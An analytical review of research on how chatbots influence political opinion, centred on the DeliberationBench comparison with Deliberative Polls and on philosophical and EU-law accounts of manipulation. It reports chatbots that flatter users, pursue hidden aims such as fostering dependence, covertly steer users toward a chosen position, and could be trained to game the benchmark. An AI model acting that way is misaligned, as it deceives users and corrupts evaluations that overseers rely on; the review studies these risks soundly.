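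A better test of balanced chatbots may come from CivicChats, which researchers at the University of Chicago and the Australian National University built for questions about US ballot measures. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes three modes. One explains a measure and the main considerations even-handedly, another argues against the user's position, and the third asks the user what values that position rests on and what would change their mind. The team is running a preregistered study comparing these modes with non-chatbot sources but has not yet reported results.

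The outcomes in the CivicChats study are well chosen. The researchers will assess whether people understand a measure's trade-offs, how confident they are in their decision and how well they can justify it. These outcomes are closer to considered opinion than a shift on a 100-point scale is, and they could show a benefit even if nobody's vote changed. But the study will not compare CivicChats with an ordinary chatbot's default answers or with a weekend of discussion among citizens. DeliberationBench makes a comparison of the second kind, between conversations with chatbots and the results of Deliberative Polls.

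## A direct comparison of chatbot conversations with Deliberative Polls

In *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had Americans talk with a chatbot about proposals from four earlier Deliberative Polls, then checked whether their opinions shifted as poll participants' had.

### Judging influence by a process

A company that wants its chatbot to influence people only in good ways needs a standard of good influence. Deliberative Polls could provide one, because people who disagree about a wealth tax might still agree that a Deliberative Poll is a fair way to make up their minds about it. They would not accept the same list of correct opinions, so the company could not satisfy them all by checking whether users move towards the opinions it considers correct.

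Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt build their standard on that hope. In a separate article, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, they say that a chatbot should influence a user's views roughly as a Deliberative Poll on the same topic would have.

Hewitt and colleagues chose Deliberative Polls because they seem to avoid three common faults of political influence: favouring one political camp, having little to do with the truth, and bypassing people's judgement. A poll brings opposing camps together and gives them a balanced briefing. Participants hear facts from competing experts that they would otherwise have missed, and they change their minds mainly because they recognise reasons they accept.

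This argument assumes that opinions in Deliberative Polls change mainly because of information, reflection and discussion. Kroner Dale and colleagues state this assumption and call it reasonable. It is plausible, but the polls don't establish it. For example, the before-and-after averages from Dallas could not rule out a tilt in the chapter on immigration. If a briefing and a chatbot lean the same way, they will shift opinion the same way, and the chatbot will look good by this standard.

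### The proposals and the conversations

The benchmark contains 65 proposals, of which 29 concern US policy: nine on taxes and benefits from the 2019 poll in Dallas, 12 on climate and energy from the 2021 online poll, and eight on voting from a 2022 poll on democratic reform. The other 36 come from the American part of the Meta Community Forum and concern chatbots, including whether they should be as human-like as possible. More than half of the proposals are therefore about a subject that most voters have never had to take a position on.

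The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and gave each of them one of 12 topics. Participants rated the proposals on that topic, mostly from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), had a conversation with a chatbot, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed their topic and the rest discussed travel. The travel group shows how much answers change when people answer twice or talk to a chatbot about any subject. That matters here because a pleasant chat about travel could change what someone thinks of chatbots.

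Each participant talked to one of six models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. On average, the conversations about policy lasted ten minutes and participants sent 6.6 messages.

Hewitt and colleagues wanted to test how the models behave by default, so the only instruction they gave the models for these conversations was not to reveal their name or maker. Participants could edit a ready-made opening message, which told the chatbot that they were taking part in a survey and wanted a discussion partner to help them explore their own views.

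No group in the experiment used a chatbot instructed to be even-handed. The chatbots may often have given both sides anyway, since some of their makers train them to. The results are about default answers, and a good result would not show that balance was the cause. The opening message also invites a different kind of reply than a request for information would. A chatbot that helps people explore their own views may spend much of the conversation asking about those views and building on the answers, which a briefing can't do.

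### How average opinion shifted

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average shift after the chatbot conversations with that in the original poll. Proposals that had gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after the conversations. The link was statistically significant for US policy (p = 0.02) and for the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01). It also held when the researchers looked separately at supporters of different parties and at people with different initial opinions.

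They found no such link in the travel group (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26) and conclude that discussing the topic produced the link. That is probably right, but the contrast is not decisive. Only about 85 people per topic discussed travel, compared with about 255 who discussed the policy, so the travel group's averages are noisier and a link of the same strength would have been harder to detect. A direct test of whether the link differs between the two groups would be better evidence.

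The proposals also cluster by topic. Twelve of the 29 on US policy are about climate and energy, and opinion in the 2021 poll almost always moved towards doing more about climate change. If the chatbots made people generally keener on clean energy, shifts on many proposals would match the poll's for that one reason. A chatbot with a mild left-wing slant might produce the same result. Baby bonds are a better test of slant, because Democrats in Dallas turned sharply against them, which a left-leaning chatbot would be unlikely to cause.

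A correlation between the shifts in polls and chatbot conversations across many proposals is little guide to the chatbots' effect on any one of them. Even a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 would leave three quarters of the variation in the chatbots' effects unexplained. Correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of the shifts. If support for three proposals rose by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 points in a poll, and fell by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 points after chatbot conversations, the correlation would be perfect even though opinion moved in opposite directions. Kroner Dale and colleagues report that views tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, so nothing this extreme happened overall. But a voter who asks about one proposal is exposed to the chatbot's effect on that proposal, which may differ from the average tendency across all 65.

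### How much individuals moved

About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. The average person's answers moved by 0.94 points on US policy and by 1.30 points on the proposals about chatbots.

These averages count movement in either direction, so they include survey noise. Suppose that nobody changes their mind, but each answer misses the person's settled view by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If these errors follow a normal distribution, the average distance between two answers is

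2 × 0.8 / √π ≈ 0.90 points,

which is almost as large as the figure for US policy. The real noise was probably smaller, because participants had only a few minutes to forget their first answers. Hewitt and colleagues also found significantly more movement in the discussion group than in the travel group, so the conversations did have an effect. They call it modest compared with the shifts that Hackenburg and colleagues produced by telling chatbots to persuade.

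### Spread and the partisan gap

The chatbot conversations resembled Deliberative Polls less in their effect on the spread of opinions. The spread fell by 0.13 points in the polls, but after the chatbot conversations it rose by 0.11 points on US policy and by 0.10 on the proposals about chatbots.

An average can hide this difference. Suppose four people rate a proposal at 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then either attend a Deliberative Poll or talk to a chatbot.

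| | Before | After a Deliberative Poll | After chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Cara | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Dev | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 2.24 | 1.12 | 2.69 |

The average rises by half a point in both cases, so the chatbot would match the poll perfectly if we compared only averages. But the poll brought the four people closer together, while the chatbot left the opponents where they were and made the supporters more enthusiastic.

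The real differences were much smaller than in this example, and the evidence for them is mixed. The rise in spread after the conversations was statistically significant on its own (p < 0.01), but it did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). Some or all of the rise may therefore have come from answering the same questions twice.

The partisan gap narrowed by an average of 0.31 points in the Deliberative Polls (p = 0.02). After the chatbot conversations it was 0.03 points wider, a change that chance could easily produce (p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, so it deserves somewhat less weight than their main result.

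The spread of opinions can rise without the partisan gap rising. If Ann and Dev support one party and Ben and Cara support the other, both parties average 5.0 before the chatbot conversations and 5.5 afterwards. The gap is zero both times, even though individual opinions have moved apart.

### Whether sycophancy explains the difference

Hewitt and colleagues were surprised that the chatbots did not reduce polarisation. They suggest that a chatbot is more likely than a fellow citizen with opposing views to tell people what they want to hear, but say they have not confirmed this.

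*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one made them less extreme and less certain. These effects came mainly from a one-sided choice of facts, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. Participants also thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased, so they would have had little reason to correct for the slant.

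But an ordinary chatbot is less sycophantic than one that researchers have set up to flatter. According to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), the standard models in those experiments had no effect on political attitudes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own study, 1,510 Americans made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. Before some decisions, they then talked to a chatbot with ordinary instructions. Before others, they talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. They made the rest without talking to a chatbot.

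The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's initial leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the convergence almost disappeared.

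Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot gave people enough information they had overlooked to outweigh the effect of its flattery. If they are right, sycophancy could explain why DeliberationBench found no convergence only if the information in its conversations was less useful, or the flattery stronger, than in their study. Either is possible, because few of their tasks were political, though one asked about a policy that would raise household incomes but cause 10% inflation. Most people hold firmer views on voter identification, for example, than on how to divide an investment.

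There are also explanations that don't involve sycophancy. If the arguments in a conversation move Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts in the same direction, as in Coppock's experiments with persuasive texts, the partisan gap stays the same. Spread can rise simply because people react differently to what they hear. Suppose that opinions start with a standard deviation of 3.0, and that everyone then moves by an amount unrelated to their starting point, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The new spread is

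√(3.0² + 0.8²) ≈ 3.10,

a rise of 0.10 points without any flattery.

People may also respond to who is speaking. A Deliberative Poll seats participants with supporters of the other party, while a chatbot has no party unless someone gives it one. Kim and colleagues found that when a chatbot posing as a supporter of people's own party disagreed with them, the gap in their feelings towards the two parties also shrank, mainly because they felt less warmly towards their own. This concerns feelings more than policy, but it suggests that part of a Deliberative Poll's effect may depend on participants knowing that they are talking with supporters of the other party.

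An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to more or less agreeable chatbots to discuss the same 65 proposals. Scoring the existing conversations for sycophancy would be easier but less convincing, because people with extreme views may lead a chatbot to agree more, or may argue with it more.

### Differences between models

Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between the six models' effects on opinion. The effects did differ on one topic, US emissions targets (p = 0.01), but 12 tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 11% of the time. But participants rated the conversations quite differently, finding DeepSeek's accurate, compelling and enjoyable and giving GPT-5 lower marks on most counts. How much people like a chatbot may therefore be a poor predictor of how it influences them.

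The similarity between models is encouraging for anyone who fears that one company's chatbot will pull voters in its own direction. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, enough to detect only large differences. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which had 19,145 participants, found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The two results are compatible, since models could move people in similar directions by different amounts.

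### Matching the result of a fair process

DeliberationBench is meant to judge influence by its process, but it measures only results. A chatbot that moves average opinion as a Deliberative Poll did may have done so without giving anyone the opposing arguments, and matching the poll's result does not give its influence the legitimacy of a fair process.

The clerk's guesses would still be some evidence, because a clerk who regularly matched the verdicts would probably be paying attention to the same things as the jury. Hewitt and colleagues make a claim of about this strength, that a match is a preliminary reason to think well of a chatbot's influence. They accept that a chatbot may change minds in a very different way from a poll. Kroner Dale and colleagues add that models could move people in the right direction by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side. They recommend using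 the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model leaves people with true beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly.

Conversely, a chatbot could diverge from a poll because it informs people better. One proposal in the benchmark would repeal the estate tax, and its text says the tax applies to individual fortunes of at least $11 million. That was right for 2019, but by 2025 the threshold was almost $14 million. A chatbot that gave the current figure might shift opinion differently from the poll, and that difference would be justified. Hewitt and colleagues therefore want people to investigate large divergences one by one instead of automatically counting them against the model.

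They consider a divergence more worrying if it benefits the company that made the chatbot. The proposals from Meta's forum can help detect this. One would let chatbots use people's past conversations without informing them, and American participants liked this idea less after deliberating. A chatbot that made its users more favourable to the proposal would be serving its maker's interests.

Old polls also limit which topics the benchmark can cover. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since 2019. That is a sound reason, but some of the largest shifts in Dallas were on immigration, so it would be especially useful to know whether chatbots produce them too. If they did, stories told by other participants could not fully explain the shifts.

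Hewitt and colleagues also note that experts have to choose what goes into a briefing, and that no choice is free of bias. They add that the idea that this kind of deliberation is the right standard comes from Western liberal democracy, and that all the data come from the United States. Kroner Dale and colleagues point out that they have to assume another random sample would have changed its mind in much the same way. The eight regional polls on electric utilities had broadly similar results, which offers some support for this assumption, but only on one subject.

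### Using the benchmark to monitor new models

Kroner Dale and colleagues would like companies to report DeliberationBench results when they release a model. They would consider a correlation of zero or below concerning and a positive one mildly reassuring, but they don't regard a perfect correlation as the ideal.

They also warn against training models to score well. A company could raise its chatbot's score by teaching it the results of past polls and rewarding it for moving users towards them. Such a chatbot would steer people to a predetermined answer, which a standard based on process was supposed to avoid, and it could use any trick that worked. Its score would also no longer indicate how it behaves on topics that no poll has covered.

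Other researchers have so far written little about the benchmark, and nobody appears to have independently replicated it, although the code and data are public. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compares studies of persuasion and manipulation, and lists the benchmark as measuring real changes of belief but lacking personalisation and moral evaluation.

Shen and colleagues' mark for moral evaluation depends on whether a study considers the goal behind the influence. This is narrower than separating good influence from bad, which DeliberationBench was designed to do. In their experiment, 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and some of the chatbots had a hidden aim, such as making the user dependent on them. DeliberationBench would not detect such an aim if average opinion still moved as it had in a poll. The point about personalisation is also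 fair, because the six models had no information about the participants beyond what the participants wrote in a single conversation.

Running an experiment on thousands of people for every new model would be expensive. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to use simulated users instead, and to call in real people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. Evidence from South Korea suggests that this will be difficult. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had language models play 640 citizens with realistic backgrounds and compared their answers with national surveys. The simulated level of support for a policy within a demographic group was off by 29 percentage points on average. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group more favourable than another, the simulation got the direction right only 49 times.

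Jang and colleagues then built simulated citizens from the survey answers of 498 participants in a 2017 Deliberative Poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The simulation did not reproduce the participants' initial opinions or how those opinions changed. In a separate test on other policies, simulated citizens often changed sides during a discussion, but with five of six models, the groups reached nearly the same final positions whether or not members could see one another's arguments.

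The main model was GPT-6 Sol, so outdated technology does not explain these failures. Simulating one person's conversation with a chatbot may be easier than simulating a whole group, and Kroner Dale and colleagues intend to check their simulated users against the human data first. They would need to compare the spread of answers as well as the averages, because simulated citizens in the Korean study often gave nearly unanimous answers to questions that divided real people.

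## When a change of opinion counts as manipulation

A chatbot may have the same effect on opinion as a Deliberative Poll but achieve it by unfair means, such as flattery. To judge whether its influence is legitimate, we need to know what makes a means unfair. Philosophers have proposed several accounts, but they disagree about which of the methods chatbots are likely to use are unfair.

### Bypassing, trickery and pressure

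Guilt trips, flattery, exaggeration and many other forms of influence fall between giving someone good reasons, which is not manipulation, and threatening to hurt them, which is coercion. The philosopher Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) surveys attempts to say what these forms have in common.

Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. The usual example is a subliminal message that makes people buy Coke without knowing why, although subliminal advertising probably doesn't work that way. Taken literally, this account covers very little, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip has still thought about what to do. A looser version that includes every influence that isn't strictly rational covers too much, such as graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs and dressing up for a job interview.

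Others treat manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind. This can be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something that matters little. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, leads Othello into false beliefs, unwarranted suspicion and irrational jealousy. Misplaced attention is especially relevant to chatbots, because a text can cause it without containing a false sentence. Supporters of this account disagree about whether the state of mind has to be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's opinion.

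A third group points to pressure. Suppose a doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms with her. She has neither deceived nor forced him, yet many people would call this manipulation.

In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. Critics doubt that pressure always works this way. Shlomo Cohen, who also published a book on the subject in 2025, thinks manipulation can't be strictly defined and that influences can only resemble the clear cases more or less closely.

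### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. *Online Manipulation* (2019) gives the example of Facebook, which reportedly let advertisers reach teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". A teenager who sees such an advert knows that it is an advert, but not that it appeared because of her mood.

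Nagging and peer pressure are manipulative even though everyone can see them, which is a good reason to doubt that all manipulation is hidden. This objection matters less for chatbots, since the main worry about them is not that they will nag people into changing their votes. A user usually can't see a chatbot's instructions, or what the answer would have been without its memory of past conversations, so much of its influence is hidden by default.

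### Definitions written for AI

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, distinguish two kinds of AI output that are likely to influence what people believe or do. Rationally persuasive output relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves.

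El-Sayed and colleagues admit that this distinction is hard to apply in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body. A chatbot could likewise cite sound evidence for a tariff while praising the user for being clever enough to see the point.

They also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Rational persuasion can still lead to harm, as when someone is persuaded by excellent reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

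Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines deception and manipulation by their results. He counts a statement as deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse in "semi-ideal conditions", where she has been given all the available relevant information and enough time to think about it. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move her choices further from those she would endorse in the same conditions.

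Suppose a voter thinks there is a 40% chance that a rent cap would reduce house-building, but would say 60% if she saw all the evidence. An answer that moves her to 70% brings her closer to that view, but one that moves her to 90% leaves her 30 points away instead of 20, so it is deceptive even if every sentence in it is true.

Tarsney's standard is what the person herself would endorse, whether or not she reasons well. Influence can fail this standard without any falsehood, because true statements can mislead. A news channel that reports crime after crime by members of one group can suggest that the group is unusually criminal without saying so. Tarsney doesn't measure people's beliefs against the objective truth because he wants to rule out a kind of paternalism. A chatbot designed to make people believe what the evidence supports, for example, might hide the side effects of vaccines so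 that more people reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

### How close this comes to a Deliberative Poll

Fishkin (2006) writes in *Strategies of Public Consultation* that manipulation may occur when political actors exploit the public's ignorance, false beliefs or partial information to move opinion toward an outcome that they want but the public would probably not support if it knew more. Campaigns for "clean coal", for instance, truthfully point out that it is cleaner than dirty coal, but don't mention that natural gas and renewables are much cleaner than either.

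Both definitions compare people's opinions with what they would think if they were better informed, which a Deliberative Poll tries to discover by experiment. Only Fishkin's definition requires someone with an outcome in mind. Fishkin is also concerned with the public as a whole, whereas Tarsney is concerned with the person who reads the statement. The average opinion of 526 voters in Dallas is a poor guide to what any one of them would have thought after seeing all the evidence.

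A poll's conditions also differ slightly from Tarsney's. Participants talk with strangers who disagree, which he does not require, and their briefing contains only a selection of the available information. The difference matters for the argument from precedent because if "better informed" simply meant "after a Deliberative Poll", no Deliberative Poll could manipulate anyone, and the argument's first premise would be true by definition. Under Tarsney's wording, a poll can still manipulate people. If the immigration chapter in Dallas left out evidence that participants would have found important, it may have moved them away from the views they would endorse.

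*Change for the Better* argues that the opinion changes deliberation produces are welcome only if they come about through the mechanisms that theorists of deliberation have in mind, and not through conformity or social power. Conformity seems to be slight in Deliberative Polls, so omissions from the briefing are the more serious worry.

Applying Tarsney's test directly would mean measuring people's views before they use a chatbot, after they use it, and again in conditions as close to semi-ideal as researchers can manage. He estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model and considers it unrealistic at scale. DeliberationBench avoids most of that work by using old polls for the last measurement, but this means comparing chatbot users with different people.

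### What EU law prohibits

The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025. The German regulator sets out four conditions for the ban, all of which must hold, in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
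4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, given in full in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, bans the technique only if it also impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The ban therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that changes someone's opinion without affecting any decision.

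The word "purposefully" suggests that manipulation must be intended, but the phrase "objective or effect" suggests that it need not be. The European Commission's draft guidelines, which are not binding, do not require human intent to deceive, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). They also exempt "lawful persuasion", in which a system appeals to reason and emotion but explains its objectives and how it works. A chatbot that adjusts its political answers to what it remembers about the user, without saying so, would not obviously qualify for this exemption.

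Article 5's harm threshold excludes most political cases. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists examples of harm: sufficiently serious effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. A voter who turns against a wealth tax because of a slanted answer has suffered none of these. The list is not exhaustive, and harm to a group counts, so a lawyer could argue that swinging an election qualifies. But an ordinary slanted answer almost certainly does not, so Article 5 bans only extreme cases and is a poor guide to what makes an answer fair.

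*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on the draft law, proposed a more demanding definition of an informed decision. To make one, people would have to understand the matter, have accurate information, be free from manipulation, and understand how the AI was influencing them. Few chatbot users could meet the last condition. The condition about manipulation is also circular, because the law uses informed decisions to define the manipulation it bans.

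### Five cases

The table compares the accounts on five things a chatbot might do to a user called Nora. It omits the two accounts based on pressure and on bypassing reason, because none of the five cases puts her under pressure or bypasses her reason completely. Each entry shows whether the account would count the case as manipulation or, for Tarsney, as either manipulation or deception.

| Case | Trickery | Hidden influence | El-Sayed and colleagues | Tarsney |
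|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora learns a true fact and changes her mind | No | No | No | Only if the fact misleads her without others |
| An answer gives both sides but stresses one | Yes, if it stresses what matters less | Yes, if it exploits her trust | Yes, if it misrepresents the evidence and impairs her judgement | Only if it takes her further from her informed view |
| A chatbot strengthens what she already thinks | Yes, if her new confidence is unwarranted | Yes, if she doesn't notice the flattery | Yes, if flattery and not evidence persuades her | Only if she would endorse a weaker view |
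| A chatbot secretly aims at the midpoint | Probably, since she mistakes its purpose | Yes, if it exploits a weakness | Depends on the methods | Depends on her informed view |
| A factual question gets false balance | Yes, if a faulty belief is enough | Doubtful | Yes, if it impairs her judgement | Usually |

In the first case, Nora wants to abolish the estate tax because she thinks it will cost her parents their house. The chatbot tells her that in 2025 the tax applied only to estates worth about $14 million or more, and she changes her mind. The chatbot's answer could fail Tarsney's test if other facts would have brought her back to her original view, even though it looks like a clear example of good influence. No short answer contains every relevant fact, so even a chatbot that tries its best to be honest could fail.

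In the second case, the chatbot gives Nora a paragraph on each side of the estate tax, but one contains five precise figures and the other only generalities. She can't easily tell what a different answer would have stressed. Whether she has been tricked depends on the reason for the imbalance. If one side has better evidence, an answer that hid this would mislead her more than the uneven one.

In the third case, Nora already supports the tax, and the chatbot praises her reasoning and adds three facts in its favour. Fishkin's definition misses this kind of influence if nobody is steering her towards a chosen outcome. Under Tarsney's, oddly, the flattery isn't manipulation if full information would have made her more confident anyway, because it has brought her closer to her informed view. Since that test depends only on the result, it can't distinguish flattery from a good argument when both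 move her towards that view.

The fourth case resembles Walter's experiment on aid to Ukraine. Without telling users, a company instructs its chatbot to move them to 4 on a seven-point scale using only true arguments. Suppose Nora starts at 7 and would settle on 6 if she knew everything relevant. Moving her to 5 would leave her one point from her informed view, as before, but moving her to 4 would leave her two points away. The same instruction would help a user who starts at 7 and whose informed view is 4. Tarsney's verdict therefore depends on each user's informed view, which the company doesn't know.

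Most philosophers accept that manipulation can be justified, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. The company might argue that reducing polarisation also justifies a little manipulation, but it faces no such emergency and could ask users whether they want their views moderated. It is also unclear whether moderation is the right goal. Levine, in *the “America in One Room” experiment*, admires Fishkin's work but worries that the shift to moderate opinions in Dallas could reflect a bias in the method rather than successful deliberation.

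In the last case, the chatbot gives equal space to the claims that vaccines do and do not cause autism, and Nora, who was fairly sure they don't, becomes unsure. On most accounts, this can count as manipulation, although those who think a manipulator must know that the balance is misleading would first ask whether anyone knew. Tarsney's test can miss such cases because it relies on the view a person would hold after seeing all the evidence, even if they reason badly about it. A man who is 90% sure that vaccines cause autism might still be 70% sure after seeing all the evidence. If a falsely balanced answer takes him to 60%, it brings him closer to the view he would endorse, so it is not deceptive for him under the test. This is partly why even-handedness needs a separate rule about stating settled facts as facts.

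False balance about vaccines is also the case most likely to meet the harm threshold in Article 5, because it may lead someone to refuse a vaccination. A regulator would still have to show that the chatbot used a manipulative or deceptive technique.

Companies would do better to test both the process and the results than only one. Testing the process can catch flattery even when it leads people to the right conclusion, and testing the results can catch true facts selected in a way that misleads them.

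### Influence that nobody intended

Many definitions of manipulation require the manipulator to have intentions, and it is unclear whether chatbots have any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries many versions of a website and keeps those that increase a target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. The algorithm could settle on tricks that no human chose. A chatbot trained on users' ratings could likewise learn to flatter without anyone having chosen that.

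One response is to drop the requirement of intent, as Tarsney does. Another is to say that the algorithm's influence is only *like* manipulation. Michael Klenk instead treats manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator doesn't care whether the method shows people real reasons. Marcia Baron similarly argues that people can manipulate recklessly, without meaning to mislead anyone.

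Carelessness is the most useful idea for assigning blame, because it depends on what a company could have checked. In 2024, the makers of the three models that moved voters towards Biden could plausibly say they had not known. A company that has read an audit showing a tilt in its chatbot and does nothing has no such excuse. But the voter is influenced the same way in both cases, so whether she was misled should be a separate question from whether the company is to blame.

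### Whether disclosure is enough

If manipulation is hidden influence, a company could avoid it by telling people about the influence. Tarsney objects that advertisements and political messages can manipulate people even when they know what the messages are doing. The experiments on chatbots mostly support him. In the studies by Fisher, Feng and colleagues and by DiGiuseppe and Robison, chatbots still influenced people who had recognised a slant or been warned of one, though the warning weakened the effect.

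How much disclosure helps also depends on what the company discloses. If Nora reads only that a chatbot may be biased, she still doesn't know which fact it left out. Learning that it has instructions to moderate her views is much more useful, because she can then refuse its help or accept it as she might accept a mediator's. Disclosure does almost nothing to correct false balance, because labeling the answer as presenting both sides would be accurate but would reinforce the impression that both have comparable evidence.

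### A small push on millions of people

Suppose ten million people ask a chatbot about an election, and a slight tilt in its answers leads one in a thousand to switch from one candidate to the other. Those 10,000 voters change the margin by 20,000 votes, which could decide a close race. Yet the chance that the tilt changed any particular user's vote is only 0.1%, and every statement she read may have been true. It would be strange to say that the chatbot had seriously wronged each of the ten million.

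People tolerate a good deal of spin from one another. Tarsney thinks this works because they expect it and because human persuaders are fairly evenly matched. Neither condition is guaranteed with AI, since one party might gain a large advantage by getting a better system a few months earlier. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions also allow persuasion in steps too small to notice, and after a year of these the wrong to the individual might no longer be small.

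A chatbot's combined effect on its users' opinions is a problem even if no individual has been wronged, because it gives a company power over elections that nobody granted it. Hewitt and colleagues treat this concern as separate from whether influence undermines people's ability to form their own views. It could apply even to a chatbot that used only good arguments.

A Deliberative Poll could also sway an election, in principle. Biden's unusually large lead among the Dallas participants hardly affected the election, because there were only about 500 of them. If a government put the whole electorate through the same weekend, the briefing would become one of the most influential texts in the country. The government's opponents would have some protection, because their own advisers would have approved the briefing and anyone could read it.

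The argument from precedent leaves open whether a briefing deserves respect for its content or for the public vetting behind it. A reader's main protection against manipulation is fair content. Public vetting helps ensure that the content is fair, but it also limits the power of whoever writes the text. An even-handed chatbot can offer fair content without public vetting, so it can treat each user properly and still leave its maker with too much power.

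### Whether even-handedness takes a side

Some critics think no chatbot could be neutral, even if its maker sincerely tried. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. Moderate views are political views too, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Declining to take a position favours whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. Models also face technical obstacles, since they learn from slanted data, and even a model that is neutral on average can sometimes give a slanted answer.

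The point about moderate views is a good objection to a chatbot that aims at the midpoint. It has less force against one that gives each side a fair case without recommending a position. The point about the stronger side is harder to answer. If voters who remain undecided tend to stick with existing policy, a balanced answer may help that policy's supporters. A one-sentence answer can have a similar effect. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, a chatbot is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and replies that the current share is 30%. Some readers will take the figure as an endorsement.

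Even-handedness itself rests on a value judgement, that citizens should weigh the arguments for themselves. Someone who thinks an opposing view is too dangerous to deserve a hearing will reject even-handedness. Deciding which questions need balance also requires value judgements. Fisher and colleagues decided that questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights needed a direct answer. They tested two models that have since been superseded. By their standard, GPT-4o did fairly well, answering 65% of these questions without hedging, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 69%. Someone who regards some of those rights as contested would rank the two models the other way round.

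Perfect neutrality is impossible, but that doesn't excuse a company from trying to approach it. Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they propose eight ways of approximating it. Noggle makes a similar point about influence in general with the example of a man on a crowded underground train. The man can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. Some slant may likewise be unavoidable in a chatbot's answers, but that doesn't justify deliberately adding more.

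### Chatbots that state their view

If some slant is unavoidable, a company could disclose it. Two of the eight approximations rely on this, one by labelling individual answers and the other by documenting the whole system. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label", which might list a model's economic and social leanings separately, along with possible causes such as its training data or the people who tested it. Users could then choose a chatbot they agreed with, or consult one they didn't. With enough different chatbots, the whole range might be balanced even though no single one was, as people sometimes hope of newspapers.

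The best argument for letting a chatbot state its opinions openly is honesty. Many readers would rather hear an opinion they can discount than a slanted answer that seems neutral. An open opinion may also be more useful to someone who wants advice on which candidate fits their values.

Labeling a chatbot's slant does not remove its influence, as Fisher and colleagues accept. People also tend to prefer models that reinforce their views, so many would choose a chatbot that agreed with them and seldom hear the other side. Openly slanted chatbots can balance one another only if their slants differ, but Fisher and colleagues note that most models at the time leaned liberal.

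Deliberative Polls suggest a way of using openly stated opinions without these drawbacks. The experts and politicians on the panels are often openly committed to one side, which is acceptable because their opponents sit beside them. Fishkin reports that in some polls advocates of coal had to share the stage with advocates of other kinds of energy, so participants heard each argument along with the reply. A chatbot that states its view is more like one panellist than like the briefing, so its user also needs to hear the opposing case.

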